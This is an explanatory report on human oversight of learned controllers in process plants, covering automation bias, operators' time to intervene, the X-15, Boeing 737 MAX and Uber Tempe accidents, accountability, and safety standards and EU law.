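*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2025) compares groups with and without AI support, apparently from the same experiment. The software named the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, and reinforcement learning supplied the exact control value to enter. A separate probabilistic model calculated a permitted range, and participants saw the exact value only if it fell within that range. Averaged over the scenarios, people with AI support reacted faster, followed the operating guidelines more accurately and reported less workload. Their situation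 awareness was lower, and the consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups.

The two papers differ on overall performance. Amazu and colleagues report better scores with AI in both tank scenarios, whereas Abbas and colleagues report a higher average without it. Averaging over scenarios that use different scoring rules could explain the difference, so the reaction times are the more reliable finding. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* also reports better performance and a lighter workload, alongside a possible loss of awareness, but it comes from the same research group and so is not independent confirmation.

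Eye tracking showed that during critical alarms people looked more at the AI's suggestion than at the full procedure. Some followed the AI alone, others used only the on-screen procedures, and a few checked one against the other. The experiment could not show which approach is safest, because the researchers treated the recommended values as optimal throughout, so someone who followed every suggestion blindly would have done well.

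### When the advice is wrong

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings by inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. It fell less for very experienced readers, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

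Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output despite contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Effort is a particular concern in predictive control because checking a recommendation means checking a forecast.

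The bias may be weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. All four studies without it used experts on realistic tasks. Three studies that also used experts on realistic tasks did find some bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker. Five of the studies that found bias recruited online workers with no stake in the answer. Results from students therefore may not apply directly to a control room, although the results from radiologists suggest that professionals can show the bias too.

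### A correction without an error

An operator watching a reactive controller sees an error and then a correction. If the setpoint is 50 per cent and the bottom valve opens when the level reaches 54, the operator can see the reason on the screen. A predictive controller may open the valve while the level is still exactly at 50. No error has appeared yet, and none will if the controller is right, so the operator has to assess the forecast to judge whether the valve should have opened.

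Suppose 95 of every 100 such moves are right, and an operator who examines a move judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether the move is right or wrong. The operator will stop four of the five wrong moves but also 19 of the 95 right ones, so more than four in five vetoes will be mistakes. Vetoing still does more good than harm if letting a wrong move through is more than about five times as harmful as stopping a right one. That may be true near a safety limit, but it is less likely when the move would only save a little steam.

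A record of accepted moves cannot show which of them were needed, so an operator who accepts every move the software suggests can work with it for years without knowing how good its forecasts are.

### How much time is left

An operator can prevent an outcome only if there is enough time to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and act:

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{act}}<T.$$

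Here $T$ is the time from the first sign the operator could see until the effect becomes irreversible. The time to act includes the delay before the plant responds.

In the column example, the level is again at 50 per cent, with a low-level alarm at 40 and a shutdown at 20. Suppose an operator needs one minute to notice an alarm, five to diagnose the cause and two to act, a total of eight. If the first sign is a forecast or a planned move, the operator needs another three minutes to assess it, which brings the total to 11.

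In one case, the feed fails and the level falls by 2 points a minute, even with the bottom valve closed, until the operator reduces the heat. The alarm sounds after five minutes, ten minutes before the shutdown. A correct forecast ten minutes before the level starts to fall would give the operator 25 minutes before the shutdown. In the other case, the software wrongly predicts a surge of feed and opens the bottom valve wide, and the level falls by 4 points a minute. The alarm sounds after two and a half minutes, five minutes before the shutdown.

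| Situation | First sign | Minutes left | Minutes needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed fails, reactive control | Alarm | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Feed fails, correct forecast in advisory mode | Forecast | 25 | 11 | +14 |
| Wrong forecast in automatic mode | Alarm | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Wrong forecast in automatic mode, move announced five minutes ahead | Planned move | 12.5 | 11 | +1.5 |

In automatic mode, unlike advisory mode, the software can start the trouble itself, and the operator may first hear of it from the alarm.

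Correct forecasts can also shorten the time. If a feed pump is failing slowly and the controller closes the bottom valve ahead of each drop in flow, the level stays at 50 until the valve cannot close any further. Reactive control also hides slow faults, but it tends to leave small errors on the chart that an attentive operator might notice.

In advisory mode, the operator's time limits how many recommendations they can assess. If a system makes a recommendation every five minutes and each takes three minutes to assess, it occupies 60 per cent of the operator's time, and two such systems would need more time than the operator has. The operator will then start accepting recommendations without reading them, which makes the system effectively automatic. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the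 computer added to the work.

Announcing each move in advance is a compromise between the two modes. A five-minute delay for the announcement would lose little of the benefit if the software forecasts half an hour ahead, but all of it if the forecast covers only two minutes. When a failure develops within seconds, a person cannot respond in time in any mode. For such cases, Bainbridge advises a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advises against building the process.

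### Why operators switch controllers off

Operators do not always want automatic control. The 1993 estimate that more than 30 per cent of installed controllers ran in manual shows how common manual operation once was, but not the reason for it. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual. She explains this partly by the job itself, which is boring but carries great responsibility and gives operators no chance to practise the skills it requires, whereas operators who keep their skills know that they can take over.

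A preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues in 1979, also reported by Bainbridge, compared operators' self-reported health and sense of achievement with the type of control system they used. Operators reported less stress and better health where the process was easy to control, either by hand or through adequate automation, and the information about it was coherent. They reported more stress where the process was fast and where they frequently had to take actions that they could not make directly from the interface. These are correlations, but they suggest that operators may object more to poor control than to automatic control.

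In a 1972 article quoted by Bainbridge, Sinaiko observed that people let the computer make most of the assignments when the workload was light, but overrode it much more often when the workload was heavy. If plant operators behave like this, they will override a learned controller more often during upsets, when they have the least time to work out what it was doing. The calls from Yokkaichi suggest a milder form of the same reluctance to trust the computer.

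In the formaldehyde experiment, participants who said they trusted the AI more also reacted faster. Those who thought it important to validate the AI's suggestions opened more process screens. A plant manager would probably want operators to both react quickly and check suggestions, but checking takes time, and the survey answers alone cannot show how much trust was justified. Managers could learn more by logging when operators switch a controller off and asking them why, because a bad forecast, a wish to practise and a noisy alarm call for different responses.

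### Showing the forecast

A display can give operators some of the information they lack. The most useful display would show two forecasts, one with the planned move and one without it. In the wrong-forecast example, it would show the level rising to perhaps 60 per cent if nobody acts and staying at 50 per cent if the valve opens. The operator could then ask at once whether anything upstream could cause such a surge.

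After the move, the operator can check only one of the two curves against the plant. If the level falls to 46 in the first minute when the display predicted 50, the operator knows something is wrong a minute and a half before the alarm. That leaves six and a half minutes, still short of the eight needed. Announcing the move five minutes ahead gains more time than comparing the forecast with the result, so planned moves should be more prominent on the screen.

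Operators could check fewer decisions if the software reported its confidence in each one. If it makes 288 decisions a day and flags the least certain tenth, the operator has 29 to assess, which takes about an hour and a half. This helps only if the model reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Outside its training data, it may report high confidence in a wrong decision, and the flags would then direct the operator to other decisions.

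Experiments on displays give limited guidance. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that people who monitored autonomous vehicles had better situation awareness with touch signals, alone or combined with a screen, than with a screen alone, and their workload did not increase. A vibrating wristband might similarly announce a large planned valve move. But the participants rated their own awareness, and a signal that works for rare road hazards could become a nuisance if it went off every five minutes. The pooled analysis of 18 experiments found no effect of display design, but it included too few studies to rule one out.

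Bainbridge also warns that operators who rely on a computer-generated display may struggle if it disappears in an emergency, so the main readings should have their own wiring. She adds that people remember information better when they have had to think about it, so a forecast display that is very easy to read could leave operators with a weaker understanding of the process than one that is harder to read.

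Displays therefore cannot replace practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator where that is impossible. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses. On a plant with a learned controller, the manual periods could also produce data that helps engineers separate the plant's behaviour from the controller's, because a person moves the valves differently from the software.

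## Accident investigations and the question of who was responsible

After an accident, the operator is often the easiest person to blame because, unlike the designers, the operator was at the controls. Whether the blame is fair depends on what the operator could see and how much time they had to respond. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct both to the second, but the best-documented examples come from two types of aircraft and a test car, not from industrial plants.

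### The industrial record

In their published accounts, the companies that use learned control at Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Google's data centres describe no accidents caused by it. The failures engineers describe elsewhere are milder, such as Petuum's faulty data cleaning and the plasma that collapsed under learned control on the DIII-D fusion machine.

The lack of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety, partly because few plants use learned controllers. Suppose 50 plants had each run one for two years, and each controller had caused one dangerous event a year. If the plants' shutdown systems stopped 99 per cent of such events, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 events led to an accident. Counting emergency shutdowns would reveal the problem much sooner than counting accidents.

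Companies usually have to report an industrial accident only if someone was hurt or something dangerous escaped, so a plant that shut down safely often doesn't have to file a report. When a company does write one, it may name a stuck valve or a bad sensor and leave out the software that responded badly to it. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) traces the failures of such systems to choices people made in conceiving, designing and implementing them. An investigator who stopped at a broken sensor would miss, for example, an engineer's decision to let the software fill gaps in the data with the last normal value.

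### X-15 flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967, a rocket-powered X-15 research aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident in which a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system lost its crew.

The adaptive system kept its gains as high as it could by raising them until it detected the start of an oscillation and then lowering them. High gains suit the thin air at high altitude, where the control surfaces have little effect, but they are dangerous in denser air. Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate near its maximum gain.

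*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight. The trouble began at 10:31:07, a minute after launch, when the motor of an onboard experiment started arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights at 10:31:28 and the loss of two dampers, which steady the aircraft, about a minute later. Meanwhile the nose was drifting to the right. At 10:33:25 the flight controller on the ground told Adams that he was "a little bit high" but in "real good shape". At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin.

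The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. The adaptive gain was still too high for the recovery. Seven seconds later, the system began swinging the control surfaces from one limit to the other as fast as they could move, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up.

Adams had switched to manual control at 10:33:05 and was supposed to disengage the adaptive system at the same time. Barshi and colleagues conclude that he forgot, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. However, the ground staff had seen signs of trouble for almost three minutes before the spin. The aircraft's data had become erratic and disagreed with the radar, and one staff member had warned that Adams seemed to have a control problem. Barshi and colleagues think that Adams could very likely have recovered the aircraft if ground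 control had aborted the mission.

Opinions about responsibility changed over time. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the original accident board recommended adding a heading display to the control room and medically screening future pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the first manoeuvre after it. They list several mistakes he made later, but also blame the aircraft's design, ground control and the managers who did not require environmental tests of the experiment because it was not "flight critical".

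A plant could repeat Adams's omission if an operator took over a valve while the learned controller was still sending it commands. Switching to manual should therefore disconnect the controller automatically. The electrical fault is relevant to plants because they also add test instruments to working equipment, and an instrument that shares a power supply with the controller can disturb it.

The time pressure is less comparable, because many plants let an operator cut the feed or the heat and wait, whereas Adams could not pause a descent from 261,000 feet. The adaptive system adjusted its gains by a fixed rule, without training data. Its failure is a warning about controllers that change during operation, but it is little evidence about neural networks that engineers freeze after training. The failure also differed from the slow gain drift in Rohrs's simulations, because the rule was designed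 to keep the gain high.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowered the aircraft's nose when a single sensor indicated that the wings were about to stall, or lose lift. It used no machine learning, but like a predictive controller, it acted on a forecast to prevent an event.

The angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was wrong by 21 degrees. A repair firm in Florida had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Mechanics had installed it the day before the accident, and the test after installation did not reveal the error.

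The aircraft took off from Jakarta at 06:20:40 on 29 October 2018, with a false stall warning already shaking the captain's control column. The wing flaps finished retracting at 06:22:33, which allowed the MCAS software to act, and it trimmed the nose down for about ten seconds. The pilots partly reversed the movement, but the software kept repeating it. The aircraft hit the sea at about 06:32, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX with a similar sensor error crashed on 10 March 2019, killing another 157.

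The Lion Air pilots had more than nine minutes after MCAS first activated, but they lacked the information they needed. The Jakarta Post (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the flight manuals and pilot training gave no guidance on MCAS. The crew of the same aircraft's previous flight had encountered the same fault and stopped it by switching off the electric trim. After landing, they reported some malfunctions but did not mention switching off the trim.

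Boeing had reasoned that pilots could counter MCAS by pulling back on the control column. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that, in a simulator test after the first accident, the column became too heavy to move after two uncountered activations. It also reports that crews took about eight seconds to respond. If the trim moves at a steady rate for ten seconds, it has completed four-fifths of its movement by then.

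The software could have detected the fault before the pilots did. The aircraft had two sensors, and their readings differed by 21 degrees during the take-off run, more than two minutes before MCAS first activated. Comparing the readings would have been enough to keep MCAS off.

The Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash of Lion Air Flight 610. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), they concluded that Boeing set off the chain of events but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors. The US regulator revoked the repair firm's certificate.

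The criminal case against Boeing concerned what the company had told the regulator, not its decision to rely on one sensor. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, describes how the case proceeded. In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the regulator about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility under an agreement that deferred prosecution. In 2024 the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement, but a year later the department made a new agreement with the company and asked a judge to dismiss the charge.

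Under the new agreement, Boeing had to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant (Fortune, 2025). The judge granted the dismissal in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The appeals court let the dismissal stand on 31 March 2026, and two weeks later the victims' families asked the full court to review the case (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

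Any plant controller that acts on a single instrument can fail when that instrument is wrong. If the level sensor on a distillation column reads too high, for example, the controller will keep draining the column however often the operator closes the valve. Comparing two instruments is an inexpensive defence, and so is a rule that stops the software from repeating a move an operator has just reversed. Operators should also record every override for the next shift.

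Many plants have a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, whereas the aircraft's pilots had to find the right switch themselves. But engineers could at least have read the rule that triggered MCAS and explained it in a manual. With a neural network, it is much harder to list in advance the readings that will trigger a large move.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

The third case involved machine learning. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to intervene in an emergency.

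The software labelled each object it detected, for example as a vehicle or bicycle, and forecast the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual behaviour of objects with that label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. The table shows what it did instead.

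| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast | Response to the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the same two forecasts | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
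| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software relabeled her, it treated her as a newly detected object. By the time it predicted a collision, avoiding it required harder braking than the software's design allowed.

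Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the car travelled about 19 metres, and the software gave Vasquez no warning that it was relying on her to act. When the second was over, the software still did not brake hard, because its designers had ruled out emergency braking that would lessen the impact but not prevent it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

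Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system. Uber switched this off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test on a closed course also found that the system would have prevented the collision or greatly reduced the speed. Uber changed its radar frequency after the accident and left Volvo's braking on, which shows that the conflict could have been solved earlier.

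According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. Phone records show she was streaming a video throughout the trip, but her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a different phone (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

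The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two operators to one. Supervisors could have seen from the in-car cameras that operators were using their phones, but they rarely watched the recordings.

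The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law keeps its accident reports out of civil claims for damages. The county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a March 2019 letter that did not explain the finding (Polk, 2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors did charge the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

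An industrial forecaster could make the same mistake with a rising level. Suppose it classifies the plant's condition as "normal feed" or "heavy feed" and discards the recent trend whenever the category changes. If the feed is near the border, the category may keep changing, and after each change the software will forecast a steady level while the real level climbs. The general lesson for plants is to keep existing protection in place until the new controller can do everything that protection does.

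In a plant, unlike on a road, engineers know most of the equipment and can list most of what may enter the process. Plant operators also usually have minutes to respond rather than seconds. But an operator may be watching dozens of loops, while Vasquez had only one car to supervise.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. Blaming this person protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

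Of the three cases, Tempe comes closest to a moral crumple zone, although Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the accident. She was at fault for looking away, but the NTSB concluded from decades of research that people do very badly at the job she was given. Uber had also removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, either of which might have made up for her mistake. The criminal case dealt with her failure but not with the decisions that had made it so dangerous. An operator can therefore be partly to blame and still serve as a moral crumple zone.

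The 737 MAX fits this pattern less well. The appeals court writes that the crashes resulted from the pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes, which puts the pilots first even though Boeing had not told them about those changes. But the investigators criticised the design, and Boeing faced the criminal charge and the payments. After the X-15 accident, attention to vertigo shifted some responsibility towards the pilot, and the later review shifted much of it back to the designers and ground control.

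Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that policymakers often respond to the weaknesses of an algorithm by adding a person, without checking whether the two can work together. They distinguish nine roles for that person, including correcting errors and being accountable. A company that wants an operator to correct errors has to provide time, information and authority. If it provides none of these, the operator is there mainly to take the blame.

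In the column example, after a wrong forecast in automatic mode, the alarm left the operator five minutes to do something that took eight. Nobody could fairly blame the operator for the shutdown that followed. It would be fairer to ask who chose automatic mode without allowing the operator enough time to respond. Doubts about authority, like those that the phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest, are easier to remove. A written rule that any operator may switch the controller off at any time, without first justifying the decision, would remove them at almost no cost.

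### The responsibility gap

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines weaken the usual grounds for holding people responsible for what machines do. A machine's maker or user is normally responsible because they can predict and control its behaviour. If the machine changes its behaviour by learning, perhaps nobody can predict it well enough to deserve the blame. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

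A common reply is that designers and managers remain responsible for the choices they made in advance. They may not be able to predict a particular command, but they decide where the controller may act, what limits apply to it and what happens when it fails.

The Tempe case strongly supports this reply. Although probably nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels, Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had sometimes met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Engineers had chosen to discard an object's earlier positions and to delay braking, and managers had chosen to use one operator per car. Uber reversed all these choices after the accident.

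The other two cases show that accountability can fail without machine learning. Boeing's engineers could predict exactly what MCAS would do with a given sensor reading, and the judge still found the accountability inadequate. On the X-15, the gains changed during flight in ways that nobody had specified in advance, but engineers knew about the tendency to oscillate. Neither outcome can be explained by the machine being too unpredictable for anyone to be held responsible.

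These cases do not rule out a gap in industry. An accident at a plant like Yokkaichi would be a harder test. Suppose one of the software's unfamiliar valve moves damaged the column. Yokogawa's engineers had built the simulator and plant staff had judged the software's valve positions satisfactory, so each group could say it had relied on the other. If both had been careful, perhaps nobody would deserve moral blame. But companies have to pay for the damage even when a pipe fails because of a crack that no inspection could have found, so victims can be compensated when nobody is to blame.

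Frequent retraining makes the reply harder to apply. When a model is retrained daily, as at the two chiller plants, an accident might involve a version that no engineer had studied. Someone would still have approved the retraining procedure and the checks that each version had to pass. To judge whether those checks were adequate, investigators would need the exact model that was running, the measurements it received and the commands it sent, so the plant has to save all three.

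## Standards, official guidance and liability law

Regulators had other equipment in mind when they wrote most of the rules that affect learned controllers. The documents specifically on machine learning in plants are voluntary. The binding rules mostly concern equipment that protects people, so they contain little about software designed to reduce steam use.

### The 2025 joint guidance

On 3 December 2025, CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published guidance with seven partner agencies on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly.

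The guidance allows a passive system's recommendations to go through a plant's existing procedure for approving changes. It advises more caution with active systems because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them", but it does not call for a person to approve every command. Where AI is changing the control logic, the guidance suggests having a person step in at points triggered by a safety threshold, another sensor or a change in the plant's state.

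The table lists its main demands, with an example of how a plant might apply each one to the distillation column.

| Subject | What the guidance asks for | Example for the column |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Limits beyond which the plant returns to non-AI control | Return to PID if forecasts miss by more than 3 points for ten minutes |
| Failure | A way to bypass or replace the AI, written into safety and incident procedures | A tested switch to PID, which operators practise using |
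| Logging | Time-stamped inputs and outputs, under an identity that belongs only to the AI | The log distinguishes the model's valve moves from the operator's |
| Roles | Defined responsibilities for developers, data owners and users | A named person accepts each new model |
| Vendors | Contracts that disclose AI features and let the plant disable them | The plant can switch the model off without calling the vendor |

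Under the guidance, each plant chooses its own numbers, which is hard to do. Owners are asked to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults. Suppose a model goes dangerously wrong on one day in 1,000, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of those days but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal days. In 1,000 days, the monitor will return the plant to PID about 11 times, and about ten of those returns will be unnecessary. Operators will accept this only if each return causes little disruption.

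The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access to it. This works for advice on a dashboard but does not fit automatic control well, because a model that writes set points needs a path back into the network. A plant can restrict that path by accepting only a few permitted values and checking them locally, as Google's data centres did.

The guidance also states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". That would rule out using a language model as the shutdown system, but it would not clearly rule out the arrangement in Rosenthal's simulation, where a language model chose purity targets. A target can still affect safety if it brings the column close to a limit.

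All of this guidance is voluntary, but a court might still treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, especially if the defendant ignored it without recording a reason.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. Its basic international standard is IEC 61508. For their safety instrumented systems, process plants mostly use IEC 61511, which is derived from IEC 61508. The document set that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition of IEC 61511's requirements, with a 2017 amendment.

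These standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with higher levels requiring a lower rate of dangerous failure. A function that acts only on demand may fail in at most one in ten demands at SIL 1, and at most one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

According to *AI at work* (2021), the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 to 4, and at SIL 1 this use is "neither recommended nor not recommended". In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that this guidance concerns AI that reconfigures a control system after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable, and does not address AI that performs the system's normal function. Engineers sometimes read it more broadly, as a ban on AI in safety functions.

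Braband, who worked at Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, who worked at the certification company TÜV Rheinland, still require statistically predictable behaviour, so their reading doesn't make approval easy. Conventional assessment treats software errors as design faults that careful development reduces to an acceptable level. Braband and Schäbe would also assign a learned model a share of the permitted rate of random failures. An assessor would then have to examine the model, the training data and how the two produce an action.

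A long record of safe operation could in principle replace that examination. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. One plant would need about 340 years to reach the SIL 1 figure. Fifty identical plants would need about seven years, provided nobody changed the model during that time. Retraining would restart the count unless the company could show that the old evidence still applied.

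### Technology classes and the next edition

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and AI used to design safety functions. It bases risk assessment on the class of the technology and how the system uses it.

Engineers can fully develop and review class I AI technology with existing methods, class II only in part, and class III not at all, according to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026). The paper places its own model at usage level D because the model forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the danger, while a separate emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function. At this level, existing risk-reduction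 measures are enough, and the model may even update itself during operation.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will adopt the classes. A draft of its general part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), applies to class I, and to class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, though the hardware that runs such software can still have a SIL. However, the draft software part appears to include class III, according to the scope on the British standards body's page, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*.

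The software part of the new edition also adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change, according to IEC (2026). Voting on the edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the same source, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. TS 22440 is further behind. The comment period for its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026, and the hydrogen paper still described the specification as under development in October. An engineer who wants to use class II software under the new edition may therefore have to wait for TS 22440, which explains how to do so.

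In Japan, the ministries and agency responsible for industry, labour and fire safety issued the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* in 2020 and revised them in 2021. The guidelines are written specifically for process plants and assess how well an AI system avoids risk separately from how well it performs. A plant can therefore set a lower risk-avoidance requirement for the AI where people or other equipment can prevent the harm.

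### Why optimisation gets more freedom than shutdown

An optimiser earns most of its savings in ordinary conditions, which fill the training data, but a shutdown function needs its model to be right in rare ones. If a column needs a shutdown once in ten years, a decade of records contains about one example. ISO/IEC's 2024 report warns that a model which keeps learning from common cases may overlook "extreme, but critical, conditions".

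ISO/IEC points out that continued learning undermines validation, because the function's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. This drift is acceptable at usage level D because the safety case depends on the separate shutdown system, whose behaviour has not changed.

Safety analysis under IEC 61508 has to allow for failures of ordinary controllers. If a plant's control system was not built to the standard, the 2010 edition requires the plant to assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. At that rate, if the shutdown system misses one demand in 1,000, the two fail together about once in 11,000 years. The plant has to prove only that the optimiser fails no more often than the analysis assumed, not that it is safe.

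That last condition is easy to forget. Suppose a learned controller runs the column so close to its limit that the shutdown system has to act once a month. Both layers would then fail together about once in 83 years, more than 100 times as often as before, even though the shutdown system is unchanged. A company that installs an optimiser should therefore count shutdowns and near-shutdowns before and after, and revise the hazard analysis if they increase.

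Systems that only give advice are treated most leniently. Braband and Schäbe suggest that an assistance system normally needs no safety integrity level (SIL) if a person can always override it. The experiments on wrong advice and on time pressure suggest that an override button is not enough, and that the operator must also be likely to notice an error and have time to correct it.

### When EU law treats a controller as high-risk

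The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A plant's controller can fall into this class if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. It can also qualify as a safety component in a listed kind of infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and critical digital infrastructure.

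The Act's infrastructure list includes district-heating networks and may include some data centres, but it does not include distillation columns at chemical plants. Controllers in listed infrastructure are covered only if they are safety components. The Act defines these to include any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover many learned controllers that move valves. However, one recital describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function. A main temperature controller is necessary, so on that reading it would not be covered. A company with a borderline controller needs legal advice on the text as amended in 2026.

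Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for certain biometric identification systems. A controller that moves a valve every second could therefore comply without anyone approving its moves, if operators can follow what it is doing and stop it.

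The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If a European plant used a system like the one at Yokkaichi and it were classed as high-risk, the requirement for authority would address doubts like those of the operators there.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

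The Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It covers equipment such as mills and compressors, and requires an outside assessment of safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether this includes a model that engineers freeze after training. The requirement would generally not apply to a learned optimiser if conventional equipment handles the machine's safety functions.

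Manufacturers often show compliance with EU product law by following harmonised standards, which the EU has recognised for that purpose. IEC 61508 is not one of them, but *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that a company can still use it to support a declaration of conformity. An ISA presentation (2024) outlines how TS 22440 could become a European standard and then a harmonised one. Until a standard of this kind is harmonised, companies have to argue compliance case by case.

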